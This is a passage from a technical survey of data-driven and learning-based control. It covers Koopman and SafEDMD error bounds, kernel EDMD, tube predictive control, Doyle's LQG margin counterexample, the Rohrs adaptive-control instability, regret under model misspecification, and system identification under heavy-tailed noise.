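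Even for an invariant dictionary, where the theory is complete, it requires far more data than anyone collects. For the example without x₁x₂, Strässer and colleagues used 5,000 samples and obtained matrices accurate to 13 digits. For an error constant of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their theorem requires 6.9 × 10¹⁷ samples, which would take over 200 million years to collect at 100 samples per second.

They attribute the gap to the bound having to cover a broad class of systems. In this example, the data are noise-free and the dictionary is exactly invariant, so there are no residuals and a few suitable samples determine the matrices. The theorem still treats the sample averages as random estimates and bounds how far they may be from the true averages, which is reasonable when the residuals are random.

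The formula for the required number of samples also contains averages of f and g over the region, so evaluating it requires already knowing the dynamics. Strässer and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that the constants may be hard to compute for unknown systems, and recommend using the bounds as qualitative guidance on how the error depends on the data and the sampling period. In practice the engineer picks values for c_x and c_u, so the probability 1 − δ in the guarantee has no demonstrated connection to the data.

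One alternative is to estimate a description of the residual from the frequency content of the data. The resulting bounds tend to be much tighter and lead to better control, but they typically hold only in the limit of infinite data, so the real system may violate them. Another possibility is to derive proportional bounds from invariance proximity, which the survey lists as future work. This would be a substantial step, because invariance proximity can be small even when the relative error close to the target is large.

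### How large the guaranteed region is

A region of attraction is a set of starting states from which the closed loop returns to the target. The region a design can guarantee is usually smaller than the true one, and with SafEDMD much of the difference comes from its use of an ellipsoid.

If the lifted state is (x, x²) with x between −5 and 5, its possible values form a curve in the plane, but the design has to work for every point of an ellipse around that curve. A disc that contains the curve has an area of about 2,040, while an ellipse scaled to the ranges of x (up to 5) and x² (up to 25) has an area of about 785. Most points in either shape correspond to no real state, and having to include them can make the design problem unsolvable. Strässer and colleagues therefore solve the program once without requiring the region to fit the ellipsoid, and use the shape of the resulting P to define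 the ellipsoid for the actual design. For the pendulum, this gave a much larger region.

Sum-of-squares optimisation avoids the ellipsoid. A polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is positive everywhere. If the condition that V decreases is a polynomial inequality in the lifted state, a computer can search for a controller together with a sum-of-squares decomposition that proves the inequality. The product of u and Ψ(x) then stays in the problem unchanged.

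In the example with x₁x₂, the matrix-inequality design guaranteed stability only in a small part of the sampled square. The sum-of-squares design covered far more of the square and also tolerates larger error constants. *Koopman-based control using sum-of-squares optimization* (2024) repeats the comparison on an inverted pendulum. With the available data and the chosen constants, the matrix-inequality design had no solution, but the sum-of-squares design produced a controller and a region in which stability is guaranteed. The computation required by the sum-of-squares design increases steeply with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomials, which makes it impractical for large systems.

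A better design method can tolerate larger errors, which lets the engineer assume more cautious constants, but it cannot correct a constant that is wrong. More cautious constants also reduce performance. Strässer and colleagues also design controllers that limit how strongly disturbances affect the state, and the limit they can guarantee gets worse as the assumed constants increase.

The guaranteed region should also lie within the sampled one. This hardly matters with an invariant dictionary. The only model error is then in the matrices, so it grows in proportion to the lifted state everywhere. In the 2023 paper's invariant example, the samples cover x₂ from −1 to 1, while the guaranteed region extends to about x₂ = ±16. Without invariance, nothing limits the error outside the sampled region. In the other example, the term x₁³ soon becomes much larger than everything in the dictionary. The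 sum-of-squares designs therefore choose the largest region of the form V(x) ≤ c that fits inside the sampled one.

### Kernel EDMD bounds both errors

Kernel EDMD closes the gap in the theory by choosing the dictionary in a way that makes its projection error predictable. Strässer, Schaller and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel-based error bounds of bilinear Koopman surrogate models for nonlinear data-driven control*, place one bump-shaped function at each of d sites in the state space. For systems with up to three state variables, the simplest bump they use has the height

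(1 − q)⁴(4q + 1)

at distance q from its site, and is zero from q = 1 onwards.

At each site x_j, the engineer applies at least m + 1 different inputs and records the successors. A small regression separates the system's own motion from the effect of each input. Kernel EDMD then combines these local estimates into a bilinear model with the same form as SafEDMD's. The model is exact at the target, which is one of the sites, because the method fixes the target's successor under zero input.

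The finite set of bumps is generally not invariant. But the bumps belong to an infinite-dimensional space of functions with a certain smoothness, and the Koopman operator of a sufficiently smooth system maps this space into itself. The next value of every bump is therefore a function of the same smoothness. Approximation theory bounds the difference between such a function and its interpolation between the sites in terms of their fill distance h. For small enough h, this gives a bound on the whole residual at every state and input in the region. The bound holds with certainty instead of with probability 1 − δ, and it vanishes at the target. One can turn it into a proportional bound and use it in the designs above.

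The main part of the bound is proportional to h^(s − ½), where s is the smoothness of the bumps. In six dimensions, halving this part takes about 4,100 times as many sites for s = 1 but, if the system is smooth enough, about five times as many for s = 3.

A second part of the bound is proportional to Δt² times the norm of the inverse of a matrix that contains the similarities between sites. This matrix becomes nearly singular as the sites get closer together, so adding sites can increase the bound unless the engineer also samples faster.

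The model's dimension is also a problem because it equals the number of sites. The theorem requires a fill distance below 0.5. In six dimensions, a cubic grid on a box with sides of length 2 needs five sites per coordinate to achieve this, or 15,625 in total. Solving the semidefinite program is infeasible at that size, because the computation required grows with the sixth power of the number of sites. Strässer and colleagues leave designing controllers on smaller versions of the model to future work.

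The data requirements are also strict. All experiments at a site must start from exactly the same state, although Strässer and colleagues expect that ordinary trajectories would work if nearby states were grouped. The theorem assumes noise-free measurements, and the survey lists rigorous bounds for noisy ones as an open problem.

Finally, the constants depend on how fast f and g vary and on how strongly the input can affect the system. Someone who knows the physics of a system may have safe values for these, but data alone cannot supply them. Kernel EDMD thus replaces a usually false assumption about the dictionary with an often plausible one about smoothness.

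A more accurate model can have a weaker guarantee. Strässer and colleagues compared the methods on a modified model of the temperature in a building zone, with one state variable and between 5 and 19 sites. With the same bump functions, kernel EDMD predicted at least as well as SafEDMD. SafEDMD with the dictionary (x, x², x³) predicted better than both, but there was no bound on its projection error.

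### Predictive control with a Koopman model

Predictive control makes the error harder to handle, because the controller relies on forecasts over several steps and must keep the real system within constraints. A common solution is to plan a path for the model and add a feedback law that keeps the real state inside a tube around that path. If the model error is at most ε per step and the feedback law shrinks deviations to ρ times their size at each step, the real state stays within ε/(1 − ρ) of the path. With ρ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the tube's radius is 0.25, so to keep a state variable below 2, the controller plans with a limit of 1.75.

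A tube is only as reliable as the value of ε. Strässer and colleagues review a tube method by Zhang and colleagues for linear Koopman models. The method assumes that the error lies in a bounded set but gives no way to construct this set. Mamakoukas and colleagues assume instead that the error changes at a limited rate. The true limit is usually unknown, and estimates of it tend to be too cautious to be much use in a stability proof. Other methods for bilinear models ignore the error and rely on simulations.

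Stability proofs for predictive control use the optimal planned cost as a Lyapunov function. Suppose the cost of a state grows with the square of its distance from the target. In the model, each step then reduces the planned cost by an amount proportional to that square. An error in the next state changes the planned cost by roughly the distance times the size of the error. If the error is proportional to the distance, this change is also proportional to the square of the distance, and when the error is a small enough fraction of the distance, the planned cost still falls at every step. The state then converges to the target (asymptotic stability). If the error is constant, its effect exceeds the reduction close to the target, and the proof only shows that the state ends up in a neighbourhood of the target (practical stability).

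Three results reviewed in the survey differ in what they assume and what they achieve:

- Bold and colleagues assume an invariant dictionary and prove practical stability for a bilinear model.
- Worthmann and colleagues also assume invariance. They require each plan to end in a region where a SafEDMD controller is known to work, and obtain asymptotic stability.
- Schimperna and colleagues use kernel EDMD and prove asymptotic stability without assuming an invariant dictionary.

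The third proof requires a proportional error bound and a limit on how fast the model's predictions change with the state. Under these conditions, if the real system's optimal cost is never more than a fixed multiple of the cost of the present state, the same is true of the model. The method also avoids the large dimension of the bilinear kernel model by predicting only the original state variables. But its predictions are nonlinear, so the controller has to solve a nonlinear optimisation problem at every step, which may have several local minima. Koopman models became popular for predictive control because a linear model makes this problem convex. Strässer and colleagues suggest the bilinear kernel model as a possible compromise, but at the time of the survey nobody had worked out a predictive controller for it.

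## How much error can feedback tolerate when the true system lies outside the model class?

SafEDMD builds an allowance for model error into the controller. Most controllers have no such allowance, and engineers rely on feedback to correct for the error. Two classical results show that feedback can fail to do this even when the error is tiny or involves only fast motions that seem irrelevant.

### An optimal controller without a safety margin

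The linear quadratic regulator is robust when sensors measure the whole state. Safonov and Athans showed in 1977 that, in continuous time, the loop stays stable for any actuator strength above half the modeled value.

Sensors often measure only part of the state, and their measurements are noisy. The standard design then adds a Kalman filter, which simulates the model alongside the real system and uses each measurement to correct the simulated state. The regulator acts on this estimate. The combination is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is optimal if the model is right and the noise is Gaussian. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that such controllers have no guaranteed margins.

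His example has two state variables, one input and one sensor:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The sensor noise v has intensity 1 and the disturbance w has intensity s. The optimal controller multiplies the estimate of x₁ + x₂ by −f, and the filter multiplies the gap between measured and predicted output by k, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and k = 2 + √(4 + s)

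Now let the real actuator be m times as strong as the model assumes. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(fk)

For q = s = 1, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is 5.6 percent too strong or 8 percent too weak. For q = s = 100, an excess of 0.7 percent is enough to destabilise it. Increasing q and s further can make the margin arbitrarily small.

The filter uses the assumed actuator strength to estimate x₂, which no sensor measures. An error in that strength enters the estimate and then the input, and the gains f and k amplify it. Doyle noted that engineers often raised q and s, believing that this made a design less sensitive. In a learned model, the error in actuator strength would be an error of a few percent in the matrix B.

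The example shows that optimality alone guarantees no margin, but many LQG controllers have comfortable ones. Doyle advised testing each design separately. He also suggested designing the filter for extra, fictitious noise, which trades some optimality for robustness.

### Fast dynamics that destabilise an adaptive controller

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs. By the end of the 1970s, several such methods had stability proofs. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how fragile these proofs were. In their example the designer believes that the system is ẏ = −y + 2u. The real system also has a second, well-damped part that reacts about 15 times faster. The controller is

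u = k_r r + k_y y

where r is a reference signal. The output should follow a model output y_m, which obeys ẏ_m = −3y_m + 3r. With e = y − y_m, the gains change according to

k̇_r = −e r and k̇_y = −e y

If the designer's model were exact, the loop would be stable for every negative k_y, but with the fast part included, it is unstable when k_y is below about −17.

A constant disturbance is enough to make the loop unstable. Suppose r = 0 and a disturbance adds 3 to the measured output. Then y_m = 0, the error equals the measured output, and the rule becomes k̇_y = −e². No finite gain removes the error completely, so k_y keeps falling, though more slowly as the error shrinks. If we treat the rest of the loop as settled, k_y passes −17 after roughly 800 seconds. In the simulation by Rohrs and colleagues, the output also seemed to settle for a long time before the loop became unstable. A smaller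 disturbance only delays the instability, because the time it takes is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output.

Sinusoidal signals can do the same, since the product of two sinusoids of equal frequency generally has a nonzero average, which the adjustment rule accumulates. With r = 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, the gain drifted until the loop failed. Delay can also destabilise the loop. At 16.1 radians per second, the real loop delays a signal by half a cycle, so a correction meant to reduce the error increases it. A reference signal of 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t destabilised the system without any disturbance. The simulation stayed stable with a similar reference at 8 radians per second, where the delay is shorter.

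The proofs assumed that the designer knows the system's relative degree, which describes how directly the input acts on the output. Unmodelled fast dynamics violate this assumption in almost every physical system. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not a serious practical option.

Later designs address the drift. Projection does so by keeping the adjustable gains inside a fixed set. In the example, a lower limit of −10 for k_y would stop the drift well before −17. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that a projection method is robust to unmodelled dynamics if the system is linear and the controller measures its whole state. In flight tests based on the Rohrs example, Gregory and Valavani tried another method, L1 adaptive control, on a small unmanned aircraft. The loop remained stable with artificially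 added unmodelled dynamics.

### Why a small error costs only its square

Certainty-equivalent control treats the fitted model as exact, and regret measures what this costs over time. For the linear quadratic problem, the regret after T steps is

R_T = Σ (x_tᵀQx_t + u_tᵀRu_t) − T·J*, summed over t = 1, …, T

where J* is the average cost per step of the best controller for the true system. A fixed controller that costs 1 percent more than the best one has regret of about 0.01·J*·T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average cost approaches the optimum.

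In the scalar example of the first section, a model error of ε = |a − â| raises the variance of the state from σ² to σ²/(1 − ε²). If that variance is the cost, with no charge for the input, the excess is

σ²ε²/(1 − ε²)

For small errors this is almost exactly σ²ε², so an error of 0.1 adds about 1 percent. The approximation does not show that the loop becomes unstable at ε = 1.

The general argument has two steps. First, the best feedback matrix K* minimises the cost, so the cost has zero slope there, and a small change in the feedback matrix raises the cost only in proportion to the square of that change. Second, the feedback matrix computed from the model differs from K* by at most a constant times ε. This second step requires the solution of the Riccati equation, which determines the optimal feedback, to change smoothly with A and B. Mania, Tu and Recht proved explicit bounds of this kind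 in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019).

Both steps hold only near the true system, and the region the proof covers can be very small. With a = 1.2, an input coefficient of 1, and equal weights on state and input, the general formula of Mania and colleagues covers only errors below about 0.0005, though if only a is wrong, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilises the system for any error up to 0.8. The corresponding theorem for the robust design of Dean and colleagues covers errors up to about 0.07 in this example, over 100 times as large, but its bound on the excess cost is proportional to ε instead of ε².

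Mania and colleagues also prove the square law for LQG controllers. The result is compatible with Doyle's example, because the law again applies only to sufficiently small errors. As q and s grow in Doyle's system, the range of errors the controller tolerates shrinks towards zero, and the range in which the law applies must shrink with it.

### What learning during operation costs

A controller that learns while it runs also has to explore, usually by adding random noise of variance v to the input. After T steps, the squared model error is about 1/(vT), so under the square law the excess cost adds up to about 1/v. The noise itself adds about vT to the cost. The sum is smallest when v is about 1/√T, which gives regret of order √T, apart from logarithms. If the excess cost were proportional to ε, the same calculation would give T^⅔. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the regret would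 then be 10,000 instead of 1,000.

Data recorded under a fixed controller u = Kx determine only A + BK, as in the earlier example with u = −0.7x, so exploration is needed to distinguish models that share the same A + BK. Whether they need to be distinguished depends on the control task. *Controller Identifiability* (2026) considers systems close to a known nominal model, with matrices that depend on a few unknown parameters. If every small parameter change that cannot be detected under the optimal controller also leaves that controller unchanged, regret of order log T is possible. Otherwise, regret grows like √T under some regularity conditions. An engineer therefore needs to explore only to distinguish models that have different optimal controllers.

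All of these results assume that the true system belongs to the model class, so that the error shrinks as data accumulate.

### A pre-trained basis that misses the true system

Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, drop this assumption. Suppose an engineer has data from several related machines, such as carts with different masses. From these data the engineer extracts a few basis matrices and models the new machine as

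[A B] = θ₁Φ₁ + … + θ_pΦ_p

Only the weights θ₁, …, θ_p still have to be learned on the new machine. The pre-training data are noisy, so the basis is slightly wrong and no choice of weights reproduces the true system.

Lee and colleagues measure this misspecification by the subspace distance D between the spans of the estimated and true bases. Like invariance proximity, D is the sine of the largest principal angle between two spaces, so it ranges from 0 (the spaces coincide) to 1.

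The algorithm starts with a controller that is known to stabilise the system. It works in periods, each twice as long as the one before. At the end of each period it fits the weights by least squares to the data from that period, computes the certainty-equivalent controller and uses it in the next period, with exploration noise. If the state or the feedback gain exceeds a preset limit, the algorithm returns to the starting controller for good. The expected regret is at most

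c₀ log²T + c₁ √T log T + c₂ √D · T

The first term includes the cost of the initial period under the starting controller. The second comes from learning the weights and from the exploration noise this requires. The third comes from the wrong basis and is permanent. Part of it is due to exploration noise, whose variance never falls below a level proportional to √D because weaker exploration would amplify the bias in the estimates.

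Sometimes the ordinary disturbances reveal the weights without any added noise, both under the starting controller and under the optimal one. The bound then improves to

c₁ log²T + c₂ D² · T

with different constants. For D = 0.01, the factor in the linear term is 0.0001 instead of 0.1.

A wrong basis helps early on because it leaves fewer numbers to learn. As a rough model, let the squared error be p/t + b², where p is the number of unknown weights, t the number of steps so far and b the bias. Learning from scratch with 20 unknown entries gives an error of 20/t. A basis with five matrices and b² = 0.001 gives 5/t + 0.001, which is smaller for the first 15,000 steps. After that, the model learned from scratch is more accurate, and the gap keeps growing because the bias never shrinks.

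The two approaches reach equal total cost even later, because learning from scratch also requires exploration. Setting D²T equal to √T and ignoring constants gives T = 1/D⁴, or 10,000 steps for D = 0.1 and 100 million for D = 0.01. Lee and colleagues suggest combining them by fitting a full model in the background and switching to it once its error bound is smaller than the misspecification. This might remove the linear term, but they leave the analysis to future work.

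### The smallness condition and the simulations

The theorem relies on the square law, so it requires D to be small. If the best model the basis allows lies outside the region where that law holds, the proof fails no matter how long the algorithm runs.

With exploration noise, the permitted misspecification D is inversely proportional to at least the 24th power of ‖P‖, which measures how poorly the starting controller performs. Doubling ‖P‖ reduces the permitted D by a factor of at least about 17 million, other things being equal. Without exploration noise, the exponent is 4.5 and the factor is about 23. Very few engineers could verify the condition for exploration noise, so the form of the bound is more informative than its constants.

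The simulations support the form. Lee and colleagues used a linearised pole on a cart, with four state variables and one input, so A and B together have 20 entries. They deliberately chose settings that violate the theorem's conditions on D and on the length of the first period.

- With a correct basis of five matrices and no added noise, regret grew logarithmically. Learning all 20 entries gave regret of order √T.
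- With a sixth basis matrix that made exploration necessary, a misspecification of 0.05 was enough for regret to overtake that of learning from scratch quickly. With a smaller misspecification it stayed lower for the whole simulation.
- Without the sixth matrix, the method tolerated more. At D = 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, regret started far below that of learning from scratch and overtook it only later.
- A basis learned from 1,200-step recordings of five other carts had D = 0.204 and behaved in the same way.

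The simulated system was exactly linear, so the only misspecification was in the basis. A real pole would add nonlinearity, which no basis of constant matrices can represent. Lee and colleagues leave misspecified nonlinear basis functions to future work.

### Errors that grow with the state

Chen and colleagues allow errors of a much more general kind. Their system is

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t + f_t

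where A and B are unknown, f is an external disturbance that may take any values, and w is the deviation from linearity. As in the small-gain argument of the first section, the total size of w is at most h times that of the states, and w may otherwise depend on past states in any way. The question is how large h can be before no controller can guarantee a bounded response to f.

The small-gain theorem gives only a weak guarantee. It covers h up to 1/g, where g is the loop's gain from disturbances to states when there is no deviation. Chen and Hazan proved in 2021 that g must grow exponentially with the number of state variables d if the controller first has to learn A and B. If g were exactly 2ᵈ, the theorem would allow h up to about 0.001 for ten state variables and about 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred.

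Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable algorithm tolerates

h ≤ 1/(12√d)

which is 0.026 for ten state variables and 0.008 for a hundred. The limit does not depend on how unstable A may be, although the algorithm needs to know an upper bound M on the sizes of A and B.

The scalar case x⁺ = ax + u + w shows why this is possible. When the state is near zero, the controller applies one very large input λ, which moves the state to about λ. It then applies no input, and the next state is aλ + w. Because λ is so large, the external disturbance is negligible, and the deviation keeps |w| to at most about hλ. Dividing the second state by the first therefore gives an estimate â within about h of a, however large a is. The controller then sets u = −âx, which leaves an error (a − â)x + w of at most about 2h times the size of the state, so the loop is stable for h below roughly ½.

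With more state variables, the algorithm probes one direction at a time, first to estimate B and then A. The state grows during probing, so each probe has to be much larger than the last. For four state variables and M = 1, with B invertible and as well conditioned as possible, each probe in the first phase is at least 384 times the one before. The fourth probe is over a billion times the assumed size of the disturbance. If the state grows beyond what a disturbance of that size could explain, the algorithm increases the assumed size and starts again.

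The guaranteed bound on the gain is therefore enormous: the gain is at most (Md/L)^{O(d)}, where L is a lower bound on how strongly the weakest input direction acts. Since exponential growth is unavoidable, a better algorithm could improve only the constants in the exponent. The theorem guarantees a finite response, but the probes would destroy any real machine. The result is still useful because it shows that tolerance to model error need not shrink as fast as the gain grows.

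The result also requires a fully actuated system, in which the inputs can directly push the state in any direction. A drone with 12 state variables and four rotors is not fully actuated. In 1988, Cusumano and Poolla found a method that also covers underactuated systems and tolerates a constant h, but it can take exponential time and its gain bound is doubly exponential in d. Whether an efficient method exists for underactuated systems is an open problem.

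### Nonlinear models that keep learning

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) extends certainty-equivalent control to a broad class of nonlinear models, including common neural networks. After each step, the controller refits the model to all past data by least squares, then chooses the input for which the model predicts the desired output. If the true system belongs to the class, the loop is stable and the average squared tracking error approaches the noise variance, the lowest value possible. If the system deviates from the class by a small enough amount, the loop remains stable, and the bound on the tracking error has one part that vanishes over time and another that depends on the size of the deviation.

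The theorem requires the parameters to lie in a known bounded set, and an example by Li shows why. Let the model be

y⁺ = u − 2y·b(y − θ)

where b is a narrow bump with height 1 at zero that vanishes at distances of ¼ or more. The true parameter is θ = 0, the output starts at 1, the target is 0, and there is no noise. Suppose the fitting procedure always picks θ equal to the current output. The bump is then at the present state, so the model predicts that u = 2y will bring the output to zero. The real bump is at zero, far away, so the output doubles. At the next step, the procedure moves the bump to the new output, where there are no data yet. Every past record still fits perfectly, and the output grows as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The model class contains the truth, every fit has zero error and the loop is unstable. In a bounded parameter set, the bump would eventually run out of places to go.

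The other conditions are restrictive too. The controller must be able to reach any desired output in one step by choosing the current input. Keeping the output under control must also keep the inputs under control. The difference between any two models in the class may grow at most linearly with the inputs and outputs.

*Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026) has a similar result for a robot that follows a target whose motion it has to learn. If the model can represent the target's motion almost exactly, the average regret per step goes to zero. The regret bound worsens gradually as the approximation error grows. The proof assumes that the robot's and target's states stay bounded, so it does not address instability.

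### When better models lead to better controllers

Kara and Yüksel, in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, show that when a sequence of models converges to the true system, whether the controllers designed on those models approach the best possible one depends on the kind of convergence. They describe a system by the probability distribution of its next state, given the present state and input. They ask whether the optimal cost computed on the models converges to the true optimal cost, and whether the cost of running the models' controllers on the true system does too.

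The strictest kind of convergence uses the total variation distance δ, on the scale from 0 to 1. If δ is the largest distance over all states and inputs, C is the largest possible cost per step and γ is the discount factor, the controller designed on the model costs at most

4Cγδ/(1 − γ)²

more than the best one. Both costs therefore converge if δ goes to zero. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 360Cδ, while total costs never exceed 10C, so it is informative only for δ below about 0.03. It also requires a bounded cost per step, which excludes quadratic costs on an unbounded state.

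This distance is useless for deterministic systems, because if a model predicts 1.001 and the next state is 1, the two distributions do not overlap and δ is 1. Weak convergence is more suitable, because under it predictions are close when the predicted states are close. But Kara and Yüksel prove that it does not guarantee a good controller, even if the dynamics and the cost are continuous.

In their counterexample, the state lies between 0 and 2, and the real system moves to 1 whatever the input. Inputs 0 and 1 have zero cost when the state is at most 1, while input 2 always has a cost of 3. The nth model is wrong by at most 1/n. It predicts that input 1 moves the state from 0 to 1 − 1/n and keeps it there at zero cost. Since the predicted state never reaches 1, a controller can be optimal for the model from state 0 even if it applies input 2 at state 1. The real system moves straight to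 1, where this controller incurs a cost of 3 at every step. The loss is the same for every n, however accurate the model.

The controller fails because the design did not specify its behaviour in states that are unreachable under the model. Kara and Yüksel show that requiring the controller to be optimal from every starting state, not just the actual one, solves this problem. The real cost then converges to the optimum if the dynamics and the cost are continuous, the cost is bounded, the set of inputs is closed and bounded, and the models also converge when the state and input vary slightly along the sequence.

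That last condition matters because an optimiser can search for the inputs at which a model is still wrong. In another example, the inputs u range from 0 to 1, and in the nth model the next state is uniformly distributed between uⁿ and 1 + uⁿ. For any fixed input below 1, uⁿ goes to zero as n grows, so the models converge to a system whose next state lies between 0 and 1. But for every n there is an input below 1 with uⁿ = 0.37, and the optimiser picks it because the cost is lowest for states between 0.37 and 1.37. For every n, the model then predicts a cost of 1.1 per step, while the real cost is 1.42.

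Noisy measurements can make the problem easier. If the distribution of the measurement changes continuously in total variation as the state changes, weak convergence is enough under the same continuity conditions, and the controller need not be optimal from every starting state. Normally distributed sensor noise meets this requirement on the measurement. The controller in the first counterexample can treat 1 − 1/n and 1 completely differently only because it measures the state exactly. With such noise, its average response to two nearly equal states has to be nearly the same.

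## What happens to the guarantees when the noise is heavy-tailed or correlated?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that noise is light-tailed (sub-Gaussian), meaning that extreme values are at most about as likely as under a normal distribution, and that its value at each step is unrelated to what the model sees. Real noise can violate both assumptions. *Learning Linear Systems under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yang and Shin, 2026) mentions power-grid blackouts, which engineers often describe with the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. The second assumption can fail because wind tends to persist from one step to the next, or because a noisy sensor corrupts the states from which the model learns. Heavy tails mostly affect how often rare failures occur and how much data a given confidence requires. Correlation can bias the estimate, and collecting more data does not remove that bias.

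### Where a guarantee uses light tails

In the scalar system without input, x⁺ = ax + w, the least-squares estimate has the error

â − a = Σ xw / Σ x²

where the sums run over the recorded steps. A finite-sample proof has to show that the numerator is unlikely to be large and the denominator unlikely to be small. With light tails, the probability that the numerator exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly like exp(−t²/2). A proof that may fail with probability δ must then allow for about 3.3 standard deviations if δ is 0.01 and 4.5 if δ is 0.0001. If the engineer knows only that the variance is finite, the standard tool is Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the same probability to 1/t². The two allowances become 10 and 100 standard deviations. Because the error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of records, the required data then grow a hundredfold instead of roughly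 doubling, as with SafEDMD's learning bound. The usual error bounds for Gaussian processes also need light-tailed noise.

The tails also matter when a controller has a safety limit. Suppose the estimate â is exact, so that the scalar loop with u = −âx reduces to x⁺ = w and only the noise can cause violations. Suppose also that the state must stay within six standard deviations of the target. Normally distributed noise breaks this limit with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹ per step, or about once in two months for a controller that acts 100 times a second. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy-tailed noise, breaks it with probability 0.002 when it has the same variance, or about once every five seconds. Bringing the probability back to 2 × 10⁻⁹ would require a limit of about 600 standard deviations.

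Guarantees about average cost are much less sensitive to heavy tails. If the noise is independent with mean zero, the expected quadratic cost of a linear controller depends on the noise only through its variance. The formula σ²/(1 − (a − â)²) from the first section therefore holds for both normal and Student t noise. It fails only if the variance is infinite, and then the expected cost is infinite too.

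### How a median restores the confidence level

Tsiamis and colleagues' survey raised the question of whether the mild log(1/δ) dependence can survive when the noise has a finite fourth moment but some higher moment is infinite. (The pth moment is the average of the pth power of the noise's size, and heavier tails leave fewer moments finite.) Ordinary least squares may still be optimal on average under such noise, but it does not achieve this dependence for every distribution in the class. Kanakeri and Mitra (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise*, showed that a different estimator does. They assume N separate runs from rest, independent noise and a finite fourth moment, and their method has three steps:

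1. Divide the runs into K groups, or buckets, of equal size.
2. Fit a model to each bucket by least squares, using the last two states of each run.
3. Take the median of the K estimates.

For the scalar system, the proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to each bucket, which shows only that the bucket's estimate is within some distance ε of a with probability at least ¾. The median can be off by more than ε only if at least half of the bucket estimates are. Since the buckets are independent, this happens with probability at most exp(−K/8), so K = 8 log(1/δ) buckets are enough to keep that probability at or below δ. That means 37 buckets for δ = 0.01 and 74 for δ = 0.0001, so the data needed doubles instead of growing a hundredfold.

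For example, let a be 1.2 and let five buckets return 1.18, 1.19, 1.21, 1.22 and 7. Their average is 2.36, and a controller built on it makes deviations grow by 16 percent a step. The median is 1.21, which gives an almost perfect controller.

Matrices have no natural order, so for systems with several state variables the method uses the geometric median, the matrix with the smallest total distance to the K estimates. A distant estimate has no more influence on this median than a nearby one, which also gives the method some protection against tampered runs.

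Robustness has a price. The error bound is

‖Â − A‖ ≤ C · d^{3/2} · √(log(1/δ) / (Nλ))

where d is the number of state variables, C is a constant and λ measures how strongly the noise excites the system in its least excited direction. With Gaussian noise, least squares has √d in place of d^{3/2}. Ignoring constants, a system with ten state variables needs 100 times as many runs for the same guaranteed error. Each bucket must also contain a minimum number of runs, which grows with the noise's kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 9 for Student's t with five degrees of freedom. Kanakeri and Mitra do not know whether these extra requirements are necessary or come from their proof.

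### Fewer moments and a single record

Student's t with three degrees of freedom has an infinite fourth moment, so this first result does not cover it. The system has no input, so only the noise excites it, and the denominator Σ x² consists of squared noise. Applying Chebyshev's inequality requires those squares to have finite variance, which means the noise must have a finite fourth moment.

Kanakeri and Mitra (2025), in *Boosting-Enabled Robust System Identification of Partially Observed LTI Systems Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, avoid the problem by exciting the system with random inputs. The denominator now consists of squared inputs, so the inputs need a finite fourth moment, which is easy to ensure because the engineer chooses them. The noise needs only a finite variance. The method also works when sensors measure only some combinations of the state variables and the measurement noise is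 heavy-tailed. It estimates the first T Markov parameters, which describe how the outputs respond over T steps to a single pulse of input, and a standard algorithm then recovers the system's matrices. The error again shrinks like √(log(1/δ)/N). Compared with the Gaussian result, it has an extra factor of T times the number of states, inputs or outputs, whichever is largest.

Both methods need many independent runs, but a plant in continuous operation usually supplies one long record. Yang and Shin analyse ordinary least squares in this setting. They assume a stable system, independent noise and a finite pth moment for some p above 2. With r noise variables and T steps, their error bound is proportional to

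√r · T^{−1/2 + 1/p}

apart from logarithms. For light-tailed noise, p can be as large as one likes and the usual 1/√T returns. Student's t with three degrees of freedom has finite moments for every p below 3, so the exponent is close to −1/6, and halving the bound takes about 64 times as much data instead of four times. The bound also contains the factor (1/δ)^{1/p} log(1/δ). For this distribution, lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the guaranteed error about nine times larger.

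| | January 2025 | April 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | N separate runs | N separate runs | one record of T steps |
| System | whole state measured, may be unstable | only outputs measured | stable, whole state or inputs and outputs measured |
| Finite moments | fourth moment of the noise | variance of the noise, fourth moment of the inputs | pth moment of the noise, p > 2 |
| Estimator | median of least-squares fits | median of least-squares fits | ordinary least squares |
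| Error shrinks like | 1/√N | 1/√N | T^{−1/2 + 1/p} |
| Dependence on δ | √log(1/δ) | √log(1/δ) | (1/δ)^{1/p} log(1/δ) |

The slower rate may be an artifact of the proof. In Yang and Shin's simulations with Student t and Pareto noise, the error kept shrinking like 1/√T even for p close to 2, and they list a matching lower bound as an open question. In the scalar system, a single record gives a fairly good estimate because a large shock W adds about xW to the numerator but also moves the next state to about W, which adds W² to the denominator. The shock therefore shifts the estimate by only about x/W and acts like a strong test input. An estimator that uses only the last two states of each run lacks this protection, because a shock in the last step never reaches the denominator. The coefficient of an input is not protected either, since shocks do not make the inputs larger.

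### Noise that a fit mistakes for dynamics

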